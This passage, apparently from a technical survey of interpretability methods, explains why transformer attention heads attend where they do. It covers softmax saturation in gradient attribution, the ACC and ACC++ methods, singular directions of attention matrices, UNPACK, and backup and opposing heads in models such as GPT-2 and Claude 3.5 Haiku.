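The relative frequency of tokens can affect a head's output in a similar way. Suppose a head gives every opening and closing bracket the same high score, and copies $+v$ from each opening bracket and $-v$ from each closing bracket. With six opening and four closing brackets, the two groups get 60% and 40% of the attention, and the output is about $0.2v$. Adding two closing brackets brings the output to zero. No bracket's score has changed, so even a complete explanation of each score would leave out the comparison of the two counts.

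### When the gradient misses the cause

A natural way to account for competing tokens is to use the gradient to measure how the model's output responds to a change in a score. But when a token's attention weight $A_j$ is close to 1, the softmax is saturated, and the derivative of the weight with respect to its own score, $A_j(1-A_j)$, is close to zero. The gradient can then be small even if the score matters to the output.

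Suppose a token scores 10, the only other token scores 3, and one feature pair contributes 8 of the 10. The first token's attention weight is 0.9991, and the derivative of that weight with respect to its score is 0.0009. Based on this gradient, removing the pair should lower the weight by 8 × 0.0009, or about 0.007. But removing it lowers the score to 2, below the other token's score, and the weight drops by 0.73, about a hundred times the gradient estimate.

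Small weights saturate too. Raising a weight from $\alpha$ to one half takes an increase in the score of about $\log(1/\alpha)$, or 6.9 for a weight of 0.001. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) point out this threshold in *Whose Effect Is It?*. They mainly study a method that learns which direction in a model's state to copy from one run to another to change the answer. With the usual training objective, copying the learned direction often changed the answer more than copying the whole state did, and inside the network this happened mostly through attention weights. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess to the objective, which rewards larger effects. An intervention can evidently make a head attend to a token that it would have ignored if the whole state had been copied. This is also a risk when testing an explanation by strengthening features.

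Saturation became a recognised problem in work on finding important components. The reference method is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces a component's activation with its value from a second prompt, and measures how the output changes. Every component needs its own run, and a prompt of 1,024 tokens in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations. Attribution patching, or AtP, replaces all these runs with a linear estimate. If $n$ is the component's activation and $\mathcal L$ the measure of the output,

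$$\hat I(n)=(n^{\text{second}}-n^{\text{first}})^\top\,\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial n}.$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every component.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, compared these estimates with real patching and found that AtP ranked many components far too low, especially queries and keys. They worried more about such misses than about false alarms. Researchers catch false alarms when they patch the top candidates, but they never check components near the bottom of the list.

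Their method, AtP\*, computes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after it. For a query, it combines the query from the second prompt with all the keys from the first, calculates the new attention weights, and multiplies each change by the gradient with respect to that weight:

$$\hat I_Q=\sum_k\left(A_k^{\text{patched}}-A_k^{\text{first}}\right)\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial A_k}.$$

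In the example with scores of 10 and 3, this formula would use the true change of 0.73 in place of the gradient's 0.007. Because it sums over all key positions, it also includes the attention that competing positions gain. Keys take more computation, since changing a key affects every later query position that can attend to it. Computing these effects directly takes time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length, but Kramár and colleagues found a method whose time grows only with the square. Correcting all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes.

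AtP\* was tested on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. On a prompt asking for the country of a city, AtP missed many important queries and keys in the largest model, and AtP\*'s softmax repair recovered most of them. Many of the misses involved large changes in attention, as expected if saturation was the cause. AtP\* also includes a second repair, unrelated to the softmax, for effects that nearly cancel on their way to the output. The evidence comes from a small set of prompts, including several single prompt pairs. A repaired estimate covers a whole query or key vector, so it does not show which feature within the vector was responsible.

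### What followed AtP*

Some methods average the gradient over many points, so that a single point with a near-zero gradient matters less. EAP-IG takes these points from a straight line between the embeddings of the two prompts (*Beyond Patching*, 2026), but that line can still pass through saturated regions, where the gradient stays near zero. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) choose the path adaptively to avoid these regions, and report circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour up to 17.7% more faithfully. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* applies path averaging directly to an attention weight, so that a contribution counts only if it raises a token's score relative to those of competing tokens.

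A gradient can also vanish when no weight is near 0 or 1. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, show this by following the gradient back through the softmax. If $z$ is an output logit and $g_j=\partial z/\partial A_j$ is how strongly it depends on the weight of position $j$, then

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial s_j}=A_j\sum_{k\neq j}A_k\,(g_j-g_k).$$

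If the positions with substantial weight all affect the output in the same way, the differences $g_j-g_k$ are zero and contribute nothing to the gradient. Suppose "Sally" occurs twice in a text, each occurrence gets half the attention, and the head copies the same information from both. Suppressing one occurrence moves its attention to the other, so the output stays the same. Only suppressing both changes the output. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair and found it in every input they examined, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset. It happens within one head, whereas in the hydra effect other heads compensate.

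A method called GIM recalculates the softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass. This spreads the weights more evenly, so positions with different effects enter the sum and the gradient doesn't vanish. GIM also makes two other changes, which concern normalisation and products such as query times key. It outperformed the better version of EAP-IG on one of the two measures in a benchmark for finding circuits, averaging 2.13 against 1.56, and was comparable on the other.

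The softmax change may not account for most of the improvement. Edin and colleagues removed each of the three changes in turn on a related task, scoring the importance of input tokens. Removing the softmax change usually made less difference than removing either of the others, and sometimes improved the results. The method also assumes that a disturbance always affects all the interacting scores at once, an assumption they call naive.

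Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that repairs at the patched component miss most of the error. They find that the error comes mainly from how the rest of the network responds, which the curvature at the component does not predict. Their correction adds a second-order term for the whole downstream network. On a name-prediction task in GPT-2, this reduced the error for the five most important components from 18% to 12%, and applying the correction in five small steps reduced the error to 3%. GIM was less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of the 13 tasks they compared, but they scored individual components, whereas GIM was designed to score connections between components.

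This is weaker evidence against AtP\*. Zhang and Wang left AtP\* out of their table because it scores different units, and their argument against local repairs uses the curvature of an MLP neuron's activation function. AtP\* computes the softmax exactly instead of estimating its curvature. A single second-order correction also fails when saturation is strong. In the example with scores of 10 and 3, adding the second-order term raises the predicted drop from 0.007 to 0.036, but the actual drop is 0.73. Splitting the change into steps helps because the later steps start outside the flat region.

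### Attending here rather than where?

All these methods estimate how much something mattered to a weight or an output. A researcher who asks why a head attended to "Sally" usually has a comparison in mind, and the explanation depends on which one. Subtracting the scores of two key positions $j$ and $m$ for query position $i$ gives

$$s_{ij}-s_{im}=\sum_f\sum_g a_{f,i}\,(a_{g,j}-a_{g,m})\,B(d_f,d_g)+\ldots,$$

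where the remaining terms are the differences in the query-side bias terms and the errors, and in any other terms that vary with position. In the table of contributions, the reason for attending to "Sally" rather than "Tom" is the "aunt or uncle" pair alone. Compared with "visiting", the "title" pair accounts for two thirds of the lead. Both explanations are correct.

Software could always compare "Sally" with the highest-scoring other token. In a head that attends to the first token by default, this will often be the first token. The comparison would explain why the head attended to a matching token at all, but not why it attended more to "Sally" than to "Tom". Using $L_j$ to compare "Sally" with all the other tokens combined avoids choosing one, but it gives most weight to the highest-scoring tokens and mixes the reasons "Sally" scored higher than each of them. Activation patching instead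 compares the same position in two prompts, so its result depends on the second prompt.

Lindsey and colleagues describe the same gap in attribution graphs generally. A graph explains why the model produced its output but not why it didn't produce others. They list how to find the suppressive connections that mattered as an open question.

Checking every comparison between two competing keys would multiply the work. In a text of 100 tokens, each head has 5,050 combinations of a query position and a key position. It has 166,650 combinations of a query position and two competing keys, each with its own list of feature pairs.

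## Can the effect of rival tokens be computed automatically?

One can compare a token with the average of its rivals instead of with each rival in turn. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) presents a method based on this comparison. The method explains a head's attention from a single run of the model, without a dictionary of features or a second prompt.

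The method is called attention-causal communication, or ACC. *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, Franco and Crovella's poster for the same work, states the problem ACC has to solve. Given a head that attends from one token to another, ACC should find the smallest set of upstream components and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended there if those components had not written to that subspace. The upstream components are the token embeddings and all the heads and MLPs in earlier layers. A subspace is a set of directions in the residual stream together with all their combinations.

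ACC takes its candidate directions from the head's weights because the number of possible subspaces is infinite. It also replaces the softmax with a linear measure because the softmax is nonlinear, so a change in attention cannot simply be divided among its causes.

### Relative attention

The linear measure is relative attention. A query position $i$ can attend to $i$ tokens, and the relative attention of key position $j$ is its score minus the average score of the others:

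$$c_{ij}=s_{ij}-\frac{1}{i-1}\sum_{m\le i,\;m\neq j}s_{im}.$$

In the invented example with "Sally" at 4, "Tom" at 3 and "visiting" at 1, the relative attention of "Sally" is 4 − 2 = 2. Because the measure is linear, the same subtraction applies to each contribution to the scores. The "story" pair adds 3 to every score, so it contributes 3 − 3 = 0. The "title" pair contributes 2 − 1 = 1, and the "aunt or uncle" pair 1 − 0 = 1. The large "story" contribution therefore drops out without anyone having to choose a rival for the comparison. Anything that lowers a rival's score raises the relative attention of "Sally", so inhibitory effects on rivals appear in the same list.

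The weakness of an average is that it gives every rival the same importance. Lowering the score of either "Tom" or "visiting" by 3 raises the relative attention of "Sally" by 1.5. But lowering "Tom" raises the attention weight of "Sally" from 0.71 to 0.94, while lowering "visiting" raises it only to 0.73.

A little algebra shows how relative attention is related to the attention weight. Drop the query index and let $n$ be the number of key positions. Then

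$$c_j=\log\frac{A_j}{1-A_j}+\log(n-1)+G_j,$$

$$G_j=\log\Big(\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{m\neq j}e^{s_m}\Big)-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{m\neq j}s_m.$$

By Jensen's inequality, the average of several exponentials is at least the exponential of their average, so $G_j$ is never negative, and it is zero only if all the rivals have the same score. If the token gets more than the uniform share $1/n$ of the attention, the first two terms of $c_j$ add up to more than zero, so its relative attention must be positive. The poster lists this as one of the two properties of relative attention, along with linearity.

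The converse fails because $G_j$ can be large. Suppose four tokens score 3, 10, −10 and −10. The first token's rivals average about −3.3, so its relative attention is 6.3. But its attention weight is 0.0009, far below the uniform share of 0.25, because one rival scores much higher. The two low scores pull the average down despite that strong rival. The poster states the implication in one direction only. Franco and Crovella apply ACC to tokens that a head already attends to, so they would not try to explain the first token here. The converse's failure matters later, when ACC is used to determine how much of the explanation to keep.

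### Directions from the head's weights

The candidate directions come from the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W_{QK}=\sum_{k=1}^{d_{\text{head}}}\sigma_k\,u_k v_k^\top,\qquad x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j=\sum_{k=1}^{d_{\text{head}}}(x_i^\top u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k^\top x_j).$$

The head matches direction $u_k$ at the query position with direction $v_k$ at the key position, and $\sigma_k\ge 0$ is the strength of the match. The $u_k$ are perpendicular to each other, and so are the $v_k$. Each $u_k$ interacts only with its own $v_k$. A score in GPT-2 small has 64 terms, one for each pair of directions, while a hundred active features on each side would give 10,000 feature pairs.

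Most of the 64 terms are often unnecessary. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, studied GPT-2 small on 256 prompts for indirect object identification (IOI). In this task the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They looked at heads that put more than half of their attention on one token, excluding attention to the first token of the text. They discarded as noise the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. Usually 20 or fewer terms remained, often only two or three, and which ones remained depended on the input.

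If the terms are 6, 3, 1, 0.5, −1 and −2, the last four sum to −1.5 and count as noise, so the signal consists of 6 and 3. Under this rule, all negative terms and the positive terms they cancel count as noise, so the count understates how many directions affect the score. Since the 2024 method decomposed only one token's score, it gave no information about rival tokens.

Lee (2026), in *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention*, provides separate evidence that few dimensions matter on real text. In each of the 5,888 key-value heads across five models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, 2 to 11 singular components accounted for 90% of the variance in attention scores. These components describe the scores that text produces, whereas Franco and Crovella use directions fixed by the weights.

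### How ACC searches

ACC splits the relative attention into one term per singular direction and keeps the smallest set of directions whose terms add up to the total. These directions span the subspace. The residual stream is a sum of upstream outputs, so ACC can calculate how much each component contributes within the subspace. It keeps the smallest set of components whose contributions add up to the total. Repeating the procedure for the upstream heads yields a circuit for one prompt.

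If the removals bring a token's relative attention to zero or below, its attention weight cannot exceed the uniform share, and this is enough to make the result causal. The converse does not hold. A token's weight can fall to the uniform share while its relative attention is still positive, so ACC may remove much more than it needs to. Suppose the scores are 12, 10, −10 and −10. The first token has an attention weight of 0.88 and a relative attention of 15.3. Lowering its score by 3.1 reduces its weight to the uniform share of 0.25, but its relative attention only reaches zero after a drop of 15.3. A search guided by relative attention would keep collecting directions and components long after the weight had reached the uniform share.

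The poster reports small subspaces throughout and circuits comparable in quality to those from earlier methods. Removing the signals changed the model's task performance but barely changed the direction of the residual stream. Franco and Crovella also found "control signals" responsible for attention sinks, at the key position in GPT-2 and at the query position in Google's Gemma-2 2B.

For each attention decision, ACC identifies components and directions. It accounts for rival tokens only as an average, and a person still has to work out what each direction means.

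### Putting the softmax back

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* reports that the linear substitute for the softmax had added spurious components to the circuits. The paper's revised method, ACC++, uses the attention weight itself instead.

ACC++ also treats every combination of one upstream component and one singular direction as a candidate, whereas ACC chose directions and components separately. In the last layer of GPT-2 small, 144 upstream components and 64 directions give 9,216 candidates on the query side. ACC++ calculates how much each candidate adds to the score of every key position, which gives a table with one row per candidate and one column per key. The rows add up to the exact scores, so the calculation includes each rival token individually.

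The method then ranks the candidates by their effect on the chosen token's attention weight, using integrated gradients, a form of path averaging. It removes the highest-ranked candidate, recalculates the softmax over all keys, and repeats this until the weight falls below a threshold $\tau$. In a separate search on the key side, ACC++ can remove signals from all positions the head could attend to, because a signal at a competing token also affects the weight.

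In the "Sally" example, the candidates are the "story", "title" and "aunt or uncle" contributions. As all the contributions grow together from zero to their full size, the weight of "Sally" rises from an equal share of 0.33 to 0.71. Integrated gradients attribute about 0.24 of this rise to "aunt or uncle", 0.13 to "title" and nothing to "story", whereas relative attention gave "title" and "aunt or uncle" the same value. ACC++ would remove "aunt or uncle" first, which lowers the weight to 0.47. The search ends there if the threshold is 0.5, but with a threshold of 0.4 it also removes "title", and the explanation has two parts.

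The threshold is the only setting left to the user, but as the example shows, it can change the explanation. ACC++ has a default threshold, set by a heuristic based on how attention weights compare with the uniform share in a given model and dataset. The paper leaves a more principled rule to future work. The greedy search also doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set, because it doesn't re-rank the candidates as it removes them.

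ACC++ produces much smaller circuits than ACC. The table gives the average number of nodes and edges per circuit for IOI, for choosing the pronoun that fits a name, and for completing a span of years with a later year.

| Task | Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
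| IOI | Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Pronoun | Gemma-2 2B | 121 | 8 | 806 | 7 |
| Pronoun | GPT-2 small | 114 | 27 | 263 | 28 |
| Pronoun | Pythia-160M | 63 | 33 | 132 | 52 |
| Later year | GPT-2 small | 176 | 45 | 594 | 81 |
| Later year | Pythia-160M | 78 | 43 | 177 | 88 |

The number of nodes falls by between 38% and 93%, a wider range than the 50% to 90% in the paper's own summary. The comparison changes both the candidates and the treatment of the softmax, so it does not show how much each contributed. Removing the smaller set is enough to bring the attention weight below the threshold, which means many components in the old circuits were unnecessary for the attention decisions. On IOI, removing subsets of the signals also often had a measurable effect on the model's performance, although the residual stream barely changed (its cosine similarity to the original stayed near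 0.99).

ACC++ traces why heads attended, but not what caused an MLP to produce a signal, so the trace stops at the MLP if the decisive signal comes from one.

### What the circuits reveal about rivals

The finished circuit, with components as nodes and signals as edges, does not list the rival tokens that lost attention, although the table of contributions contains the numbers for them. Sometimes the signals still make the competition clear. On the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the correct next word for GPT-2 small is "Kelly". Four heads write a signal onto "Kelly" that an automatic labelling system describes as "second item in a parallel pair", and another head writes the same signal onto the final "to". This match makes a later head attend to "Kelly" and, according to the paper, suppresses "Jack". Kamath and colleagues had to look for this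 kind of inhibitory effect by hand.

When the correct name comes first in the sentence, this signal can't identify it, so the same later head relies on more general cues about parallel structure. In GPT-2 small, circuits for different prompts form two clusters based on the order of the names, while in Pythia-160M they cluster by the wording of the sentence.

### Are singular directions features?

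A singular direction helps a reader only if it corresponds to something they can interpret. The SVD computes these directions from the weight matrix, without reference to meaning. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) ask when singular directions should match interpretable features.

A toy model compresses 20 known features into 10 dimensions and has one attention head. The head learns to attend when one particular feature is present at the query position and another at the key position. After training, the head's matrix had a single large singular value. Its left singular vector pointed along the query-side feature and its right singular vector along the key-side feature. The two features had also become perpendicular to all the others, which reduces interference.

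A larger version had 100 features in 50 dimensions, and its head had to respond to 20 feature pairs of different strengths. All 40 features in these pairs again aligned with singular vectors, and the singular values followed the strengths of the pairs. The different strengths matter because when two singular values are equal, any rotation of the two directions fits equally well, so the SVD does not determine the individual directions.

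For a head that responds to one feature pair, Franco and colleagues prove what the directions must be. If the columns of $D$ are all the features that can occur at the query position and $d_f$ is the one the head responds to, the left singular vector after training is

$$u_1\propto (DD^\top)^{-1}d_f,$$

and the same formula with the key-side features gives the right singular vector. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, $DD^\top$ is a multiple of the identity matrix and $u_1$ points exactly along $d_f$. Otherwise it is tilted. With only two features in a plane, $u_1$ is perpendicular to the feature that the head should ignore. If the cosine similarity of the two features is 0.5, $u_1$ is 30 degrees away from $d_f$. At a similarity of 0.9 it is 64 degrees away. The head then picks out what distinguishes the feature from its neighbour. That is sensible for detecting the feature,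 but someone who took the singular vector for the feature itself would be mistaken. Features for related concepts, such as "aunt" and "uncle", may well be this close.

Real heads are harder in other ways too. A head with 64 dimensions has at most 64 singular directions on each side, so if it responds to hundreds of features, it cannot give each one its own direction. A single term can also represent two different reasons to attend, because the product $(x_i^\top u_k)(v_k^\top x_j)$ is positive when both factors are positive and when both are negative.

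Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Franco and colleagues could not directly check whether features align with singular vectors. Instead, they tested whether a few singular directions account for most of an attention score, as they should if the features align, and found this pattern in GPT-2 and Pythia. The result supports alignment but doesn't establish it, because a few directions could also dominate a score without corresponding to anything interpretable.

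The labels produced for ACC++ test readability more directly. Tracing 100 IOI prompts in each of three models gave 13,406 signals in GPT-2 small, 15,316 in Pythia-160M and 22,223 in Gemma-2 2B, or 134 to 222 signals per prompt, far too many to read by hand. For each signal, software collected the token pairs in ordinary text on which it was strongest, and a language model wrote a short description. A language model then judged whether the description fitted these strong examples and random ones.

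| | GPT-2 small | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median accuracy of the judge | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Signals that count as interpretable | 63% | 50% | 31% |

The median accuracy for SAE features in earlier work was 0.76. A signal counts as interpretable if the judge accepts its description significantly more often on the strong examples than on the random ones. This is a lenient test, and the paper presents it as a way to tell signal from noise rather than a measure of how good a description is. Even so, more than two thirds of the signals in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models, did not pass. In that model, ACC++ can automatically find what made a head attend, but a person still has to interpret most of the directions it finds.

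### Attention as a lookup

*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, May 2026) treats attention and MLP layers as the same lookup operation, $\phi(S)\,U$, in which scores $S$ select among values $U$. In attention, the softmax does the selecting. In an MLP, each neuron's input weights act as a key, its activation function determines how strongly it is selected, and its output weights are the value. The paper's method, UNPACK, starts with the logit of the predicted token and passes credit backward through these lookups to the input tokens, without using singular directions or features.

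UNPACK deals with the softmax partly by measuring an upstream component's influence on a head as the standard deviation of the component's contributions to the scores of all the keys. A component that raises every score equally gets zero, as it should. But the standard deviation does not depend on which key benefits. In the "Sally" example, the contributions of "title" are 2, 2 and 0, and those of "aunt or uncle" are 1, 0 and 0. The standard deviation is twice as high for "title", although "aunt or uncle" does more to direct attention to "Sally".

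When UNPACK passes credit backward, it uses the attention weights that the head produced. The basic version divides a head's credit among the key positions, either by their weights alone or by their weights and how much their values support the prediction. It then divides each position's credit among the upstream components in proportion to their contributions to that position's score. If three components had contributed "story", "title" and "aunt or uncle", which add 3, 2 and 1 to the score of "Sally", half of that position's credit would go to "story", even though removing it would not change the attention. A rival token whose score has been lowered by an inhibitory signal gets little credit, because it has little attention weight left.

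Chen and colleagues tested UNPACK on 100 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small. Versions that followed only the keys ranked the correct name as the most important token on at most 21% of prompts. The best version, which also followed the queries and values, did so on 97%. Another version that followed keys, queries and values scored 64%, but 99% when the researchers excluded the first token, which had received credit as an attention sink. The best version largely avoids this problem by giving a token less credit if its value does not point in the direction of the attention output.

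UNPACK can also detect suppression. When Chen and colleagues traced support for the wrong name, which occurs twice in the prompt, its first occurrence received 22.2% of the positive credit and its second 7.3%. In control prompts with three different names, the name in the position of the second occurrence received 23.9% when they traced support for it. In GPT-2 small, the second occurrence triggers the heads that suppress the repeated name, so a drop there is expected. The gap between the two occurrences also appeared in all five Pythia models tested, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

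To check the influence scores, Chen and colleagues removed components from the input to later attention layers and measured how much worse the Pythia models became at predicting text. Within a layer, the rank correlation between a component's score and the drop in performance averaged from 0.72 to 0.86, depending on the model. However, this test summarised a component's contributions by their absolute mean, which counts shifts that affect all keys equally. The standard deviation ignores such shifts, so the experiment is not a clean test of how UNPACK handles competition.

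UNPACK identifies the tokens, components and routes that carried information to the output, and whether each route passed through a head's queries, keys or values. It does not identify features or the rival tokens that a head could have attended to instead. Its rankings also need some guidance from the researcher, because MLPs and early heads accumulate large totals simply from having many routes pass through them. Chen and colleagues had to specify whether to look at queries, keys or values to recover the known IOI circuit. They list ranking without such prior hypotheses as an open problem.

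## What changes when several heads do one job?

ACC++ can find the signals that made one head attend to "Sally", but whether those signals explain the model's answer depends on the other heads. One head can take over from another, two heads can push the answer in opposite directions, and several heads may together produce a behaviour that none shows alone.

### Heads that take over

Kamath and colleagues encountered the first case when they tested their explanation of the Aunt Sally prompt. They chose heads with high head loadings between "Sally" and the second "Aunt" and suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features of "Sally" only in those heads' QK circuits. Claude 3.5 Haiku then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names instead. The result supported the explanation, but they had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads, or fewer than half as many when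 they froze the attention of the other heads.

A head with frozen attention still copies from the tokens it attended to in the original run, but it cannot start attending to "Sally" because an earlier head has stopped doing so. The difference between the two experiments therefore comes from attention that changed during the intervention. A QK attribution on the original run does not reveal this change, because the compensating heads were not yet attending to "Sally". The comparison also doesn't identify those heads or the features they responded to.

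Researchers first studied this kind of replacement in GPT-2 small, on the IOI task. Three heads called name movers copy the correct name to the end of the sentence. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing them reduces the correct name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. The combined direct contribution of eight other heads, which Wang and colleagues identified as backups in 2023, rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

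*The Hydra Effect* (2023) uses a toy model to show why a small effect is hard to interpret. Let a component pass on its input $u$ as $x=u$, and let the output be

$$y=x+f(x,u).$$

If $f=-x$, a later component always cancels $x$, and the output is zero whether or not $x$ is present. If $f$ is zero when $x$ is present and $u$ when $x$ is removed, the output is always $u$. Removing $x$ doesn't change the output in either case, although $x$ never affected the output in the first case and was fully replaced by $f$ in the second.

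To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing each head twice, once with the name movers in place and once without them. A backup is a head whose effect grows. If $m(R)$ is the lead of the correct name after removing the set of heads $R$, a simplified version of the score for head $u$, given that the set $S$ is gone, is

$$\text{growth}_u=\big[m(S)-m(S\cup\{u\})\big]-\big[m(\varnothing)-m(\{u\})\big].$$

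The example below uses the lead between two names, while the actual score uses changes in the whole output distribution. Suppose one head adds 2 to the lead, and a backup adds 2 only when the first head is missing. Removing either head leaves the lead at 2, and removing both brings it to 0. Testing the heads one at a time therefore can't distinguish either from a head with no part in the task. But removing the backup lowers the lead by 2 when the first head is missing and by 0 when it is present, so the growth for the backup is $(2-0)-(2-2)=2$.

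On the IOI task, this ranking separated the eight known backups from the other 133 candidate heads with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing heads one at a time scored 0.603, and AtP\* scored 0.665. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the known backups at their original outputs, the correct name lost a further 0.57 of its lead. The backups therefore repair part of the damage by changing their outputs.

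The results outside this task are weaker. Growth and independently measured repair agreed in direction in 11 of 12 tests on IOI and repeated sequences, but their average rank correlation was only 0.12. In all eight other models tested, induction heads chosen by growth completed a circuit better than random heads did, but they beat the model's next-best induction heads in only five.

### Was the backup idle before?

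Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of what looks like a reserve stepping in is a component that had been opposing the removed signal all along. Instead of deleting a signal, they vary its strength $\lambda$, from 1 in the ordinary run through 0, where the signal is gone, to −1, where it has its value for the opposite answer. Within this range, a later component's contribution to the answer is close to a straight line:

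$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda.$$

A component with a negative slope $\gamma$ is called a "counterweight". If "own" is 1 and $\gamma$ is −1.5, the component contributes −0.5 in the ordinary run and +1 when the signal is gone. Someone who compared only these two runs would conclude that the component had changed its behavior to make up for the missing signal, although it follows the same rule in both.

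Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true-or-false statements in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of 81 downstream directions, such as single neurons or parts of a head's output, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at held-out strengths, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. On IOI in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

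The main experiments cover one task, and the researchers chose the directions because they promote or suppress words related to truth, so the share of counterweights is weak evidence about models in general. But the account fits what Gong and colleagues saw. Calling their backup heads "dormant" is too strong, because the heads already contributed 0.57 before any removal, and the response grew gradually as more name movers were removed.

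Removing heads can also cause backup heads to contribute more and opposing heads to suppress less at the same time. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), a study of compression, removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. By the tenth removal, the backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress a repeated token had almost stopped doing so. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected backup heads did not reproduce the backups' response, so that response must also depend on less direct routes.

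Normalisation is another possible explanation, but it seems to matter little here. Removing a head can shrink the residual stream, and dividing by a smaller size then enlarges every other contribution. Rushing and Nanda had earlier attributed part of self-repair to this effect. Ahmad and colleagues put its share of the response they audited at 4.5% or less, and the backup ranking of Gong and colleagues improved from 0.941 to 0.983 when they held the normalisation fixed.

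### Heads that disagree

Heads can also oppose each other as part of how the model reaches an answer. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" It answered "Yes", and it answered "No" when they replaced "yellow" with "red". They expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and then compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. Both answers traced back to features on the token "banana", but the differences between those features did not explain the different answers.

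"Concordance heads" carried the information in the yellow case, and "discordance heads" carried it in the red case. In both groups, the attention scores came from query-side colour features paired with key-side banana features. The yellow-banana pairs raised the scores in the concordance heads and lowered them in the discordance heads, while the red-banana pairs did the reverse. When a concordance head attends to "banana", its OV circuit writes a feature for plausible properties of things, while a discordance head's OV circuit writes one for discordant statements.

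To test this, Kamath and colleagues changed the query-side input to both groups of heads on the yellow prompt, strengthening one "red" feature and suppressing one "yellow" feature. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No", even at moderate strengths. Scaling the output of a single head from either group could also flip the answer, and scaling several heads had a stronger effect.

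Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that a statement may have to pass several checks to count as correct, while one failed check is enough to reject it. A person, for example, can reject 24×4 = 1023331 by its size alone. This explanation would require different concordance heads to check different properties, which the experiments did not establish. The asymmetry could also arise if discordance heads had a larger effect on the output.

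The same heads distinguish "18+5=23?" from "18+6=23?". At "23", a query-side feature for numbers separated by 5 interacts with the second number in the sum. When that number is "5", the interaction raises the scores of the concordance heads and lowers those of the discordance heads. When it is "6", the interaction does the opposite. Here too, there was no clear evidence that the model calculates the sum before comparing it with 23.

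The model answered "Yes" on the yellow prompt partly because the discordance heads did not attend. Even a full explanation of the concordance heads' attention would leave this out, and the graph has no strong edge that would lead a researcher to it. Kamath and colleagues saw the contrast by comparing the graphs for two prompts.

### One behaviour across many heads

When one head replaces or opposes another, a researcher can still describe each head separately. Attention superposition would be harder to deal with, because no single head would show the behaviour. Jermyn and colleagues tested for it with multi-token transcoders in *Progress on Attention* (April 2025).

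A multi-token transcoder works in three steps. An encoder calculates how active each feature is at every position. The feature's activations then move between positions, using a mixture of the original heads' attention weights. Finally, a decoder writes the feature's output direction at the destination. If $z_{f,j}$ is the activation of feature $f$ at position $j$ and $d_f$ its output direction, the output at position $i$ is, apart from constants,

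$$\hat y_i=\sum_f d_f\sum_j\Big(\ell_{f,0}I_{ij}+\sum_h \ell_{f,h}A^h_{ij}\Big)z_{f,j}.$$

The learned number $\ell_{f,h}$ determines how much feature $f$ uses head $h$, and $\ell_{f,0}$ lets it stay at its own position. These numbers make up the feature's head loading vector and can be negative. For example, many features combine positive attention to the current token with negative attention to the previous one, and Jermyn and colleagues don't know why. The transcoder takes the attention weights from the original model, so it cannot explain why a head attends where it does.

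Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model and compared them with a version in which each feature could use only one head. At equal error, the restricted version usually needed 2 to 4 times as many active features. Its features were also harder to interpret and more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated. They called this a "moderate update" towards attention superposition and asked readers to treat the results as preliminary.

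The comparison shows that mixtures of heads describe the movement of information more compactly, but duplicated heads could produce this result. If three heads all copy the same information, the restricted version needs three features where a mixture needs one, even though each head is easy to understand. The induction features suggest that this happens to some extent, since they relied mainly on known induction heads and often used nearly identical mixtures of them.

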